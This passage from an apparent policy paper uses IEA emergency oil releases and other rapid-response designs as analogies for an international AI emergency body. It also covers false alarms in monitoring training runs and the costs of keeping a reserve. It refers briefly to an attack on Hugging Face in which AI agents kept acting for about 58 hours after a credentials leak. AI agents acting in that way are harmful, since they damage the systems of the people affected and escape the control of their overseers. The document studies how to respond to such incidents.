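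Another explanation is that members do not want to share. During the Gulf crisis of 1990, Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA Snubs Bush on Strategic Oil* predicted that Japan and Germany would probably refuse if the agency called on them. That was a journalist's guess, but the formula does require far more of a government than a stock release. The government has to make its citizens use less fuel and may have to send oil to its neighbours, whereas in a release it usually sells or lends oil from storage and sets its own timetable.

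#### The releases that members agreed to

IEA members have released oil stocks together in 1991, 2005 and 2011, twice in 2022, and in 2026. The size of a disruption does not predict whether they act. IEA (2012) lists eight major disruptions between 1978 and 2011, and members responded jointly to three of them. These included the two smallest, caused by hurricanes and the Libyan war, which each cut supplies by about 1.5 million barrels a day. Members did not act jointly when the Iranian revolution cut supplies by 5.6 million barrels a day. The IEA says it also considers how long a disruption will last and how much extra oil producers can supply, which may explain some of the difference.

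The 2026 release was the largest. War in the Middle East began on 28 February and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about 20 million barrels a day passed in 2025. Early in the crisis, the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said governments saw no need for a joint release, Argus Media reported, but members changed their minds within days.

| Date | Event | Days since the war began |
|---|---|---|
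| 10 March 2026 | IEA members hold an extraordinary meeting | 10 |
| 11 March | All 32 agree to release 400 million barrels | 11 |
| 16 March | The earliest date Japan gives for its first release | 16 |
| End of March | American and European stocks start to become available | About 31 |
| 15 October | Members have released about 330 million barrels | 229 |
| 13 November | The total reaches 349 million | 258 |
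| End of February 2027 | The IEA expects a total of about 420 million | About 365 |

The October figure comes from Xinhua's *IEA says total oil stock releases to exceed 400 mln barrels* (2026), and the last two from Al Bayan's *وكالة الطاقة الدولية*.

The release began quickly but was small compared with the loss. In March, exports through the strait fell to less than a tenth of their previous level, a loss of at least 18 million barrels a day before producers found other routes. In May, the joint release was adding 2.5 million barrels a day, according to the IEA, or about a seventh of the March loss.

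It is unclear whether the crisis met the treaty's 7 percent condition. The loss equalled about 17 percent of world oil demand, but the formula counts only members' supplies, and much of the lost oil had been going to Asian countries outside the IEA. The agency's announcement of the release did not mention the formula.

#### What the oil case supports

The oil case supports the explanation based on the burden of acting and weakens the one based on voting rules. IEA members have not used the formula, even though it has the easier voting rule, but they have agreed on releases, and in 2011 and 2026 every member agreed. Selling oil at a high price is much easier for them than rationing it at home.

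It also helped that high oil prices hurt every member. Oil trades on a world market, so when one member releases oil from its reserves, prices fall for all of them, and voters everywhere notice the price of fuel.

The United States was again the lead state. Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) reports that it promised 172 million barrels, 43 percent of the total, and that Japan promised 80 million. Both might have acted without the agency. Reuters' *IEA Tackles Iran War Oil Price Spikes with Record Stocks Release Plan* (2026) reports that Japan's prime minister said her country would not wait for formal IEA approval. The United States has released oil alone several times. The 90-day rule still made a difference, because it required importing members to have oil in storage before the war.

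E&E News' *Trump officials scorned IEA. Now it's helping them navigate an oil crisis* reports that the American government accepted the IEA's help even though the US energy secretary had repeatedly attacked the agency's climate modelling in the weeks before. This is mildly encouraging for an AI body, given the Trump administration's hostility to global regulation. But the IEA was helping the administration lower fuel prices, whereas a body that ordered a pause would be asking it to stop American companies.

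The weak point was delivery, because the vote fixed how much oil members would release but let them choose the period. Many slowed down once the worst seemed over. US withdrawals fell by about half between June and July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*, and most of the oil still to come was crude, while the shortage was increasingly in fuels such as diesel. Hürriyet Daily News' *IEA urges faster diesel releases as supplies tighten* reports that the larger economies agreed on further releases in October only after the United States threatened to halt diesel exports to Europe.

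### Which designs could have acted during the Hugging Face attack

About 58 hours passed between the first leak of Hugging Face's credentials and the agents' last action. The table compares that period with the time each design takes to act after a valid request. It compares only speed, because some of the designs, such as firefighting planes, would be no use against a hacker.

| Design | Time from request to action | Within 58 hours? |
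|---|---|---|
| Equipment controlled by officials, as in rescEU | 3–24 hours | Yes |
| A neighbour's forces, as in Benin | Same day | Yes |
| Cash released by officials, as at WHO | Often 24 hours | Yes |
| Chips that need a new licence every day, not yet built | About 24 hours | Yes, for most chips |
| EU Cybersecurity Reserve | Up to 48 hours for an answer, then time to start | Possibly |
| Challenge inspection | 39–120 hours after notice | Only in the fastest case |
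| Joint oil release of 2026 | 1 day from meeting to decision, then 5 or more to the first Japanese oil | The decision only |
| Withdrawal order under the EU's AI Act | Normally ten working days or more for the developer to reply | Only with a much shorter hearing |
| EU Battlegroup | 15 days | No |
| Oil-sharing formula | Up to 23 days | No |
| Iran snapback | 30 days | No |
| World Bank insurance | At least 14 weeks | No |

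Even the "yes" answers assume that Hugging Face asked for help in the first hour. If it had asked 13 hours into the attack, 45 hours would have remained, and the Cybersecurity Reserve's answer could have arrived after the attack was over.

Outsiders could have helped on Hugging Face's servers, but they could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, because nobody knew which developer to address until a week after the attack ended.

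An earlier warning would have made more difference than a faster response. If OpenAI had called for outside help after it made its discovery on 5 July, even the slowest challenge inspection could have begun on 10 July, the day before the break-in, assuming the inspectors left at once. A Battlegroup would still have arrived too late, because it takes 15 days to deploy.

### The costs of staying ready

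A reserve costs money every year, even if no one uses it. Members' emergency stockpiles held 1.2 billion barrels of oil before the release, which would be worth about $115 billion at the mid-November price of about $96 a barrel in Arab News' *IEA* (2026). Governments can sell unused oil later, sometimes at a profit, but they can't resell an engineer's unused hours. The Cybersecurity Reserve recovers some of the value of those hours by converting them into training.

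Reserves also decay. A US government watchdog warned in October 2026 that the country's oil reserve was ageing and shrinking and had no target size (Occhino, 2026, *The IEA wants to empty its oil reserves faster*). An AI reserve would probably decay faster, because models change every few months and an engineer trained on last year's systems may not understand the new ones.

#### False alarms

Dangerous events are rare, so most alarms will be false even if the detector is accurate. Suppose an authority monitors 1,000 large training runs a year, one of which is dangerous. Its detector flags a dangerous run 90 percent of the time and a harmless one 2 percent of the time. If the authority halted every flagged run, it would order about 20 needless halts a year, and only about one halt in 23 would be justified.

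That could still be worthwhile if each halt lasted a day and the danger was catastrophic, but it would be hard to defend if each lasted a month. Automatic triggers should therefore start only short pauses, and longer ones should require evidence or a vote.

#### Misuse and careless reliance

Officials may also use a reserve for purposes other than emergencies. Clayton (2012) notes that the United States has sold oil from its strategic stocks to raise revenue and to counter rising heating-oil prices. High prices push politicians to use the IEA's system, although the IEA insists that it is not meant for controlling prices. Emergency powers over AI would attract similar pressure. For example, a government might call a pause just before a foreign rival released a better model.

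Finally, people who expect a rescue may take less care. A developer could spend less on security if it knew that a public team would clean up after its agents for free. Governments can limit this by charging the developer for the response. They could also copy the oil rules that make companies store emergency stocks. For example, they could require each large developer to keep some engineers and chips available for incidents at other companies. Developers would then pay for part of the reserve, and they would know that rivals' engineers might examine their mistakes.

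### How much weight nine episodes can bear

Nine episodes are very few for testing seven explanations. If seven characteristics unrelated to the outcome were each present in five of the nine episodes at random, there would be about a 5 percent chance that at least one matched the outcome exactly. The risk of a misleading match is higher in practice, because whoever fills in such a table already knows which arrangements acted.

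The cases were not chosen at random either. Rwanda and the Battlegroups are famous because they failed, and organisations publicise their successes. Several episodes involve the same states or organisation, so they are not fully independent. The comparison also mixes soldiers, money and inspections, so "acting" can mean anything from making a US$500,000 grant to launching an invasion.

Governments' stated reasons are also weak evidence. Meyer and colleagues cite research that found some EU reports on military operations had two versions, with the sensitive lessons withheld from member states. Refusals are even harder to study than operations, because officials often let a proposal drop without formally rejecting it.

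The greatest gap in the evidence concerns deterrence. The IEA says its stocks can calm markets even when members release nothing, and the possibility of a challenge inspection may have discouraged some chemical weapons programmes. If so, counting how often each was used underrates both. A researcher could look for partial evidence, such as whether oil prices fell after officials mentioned a possible release, or whether a government changed its plans when it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. A new AI body would have no such record at first, so governments would have to judge it by its drills and by how it handled small incidents.
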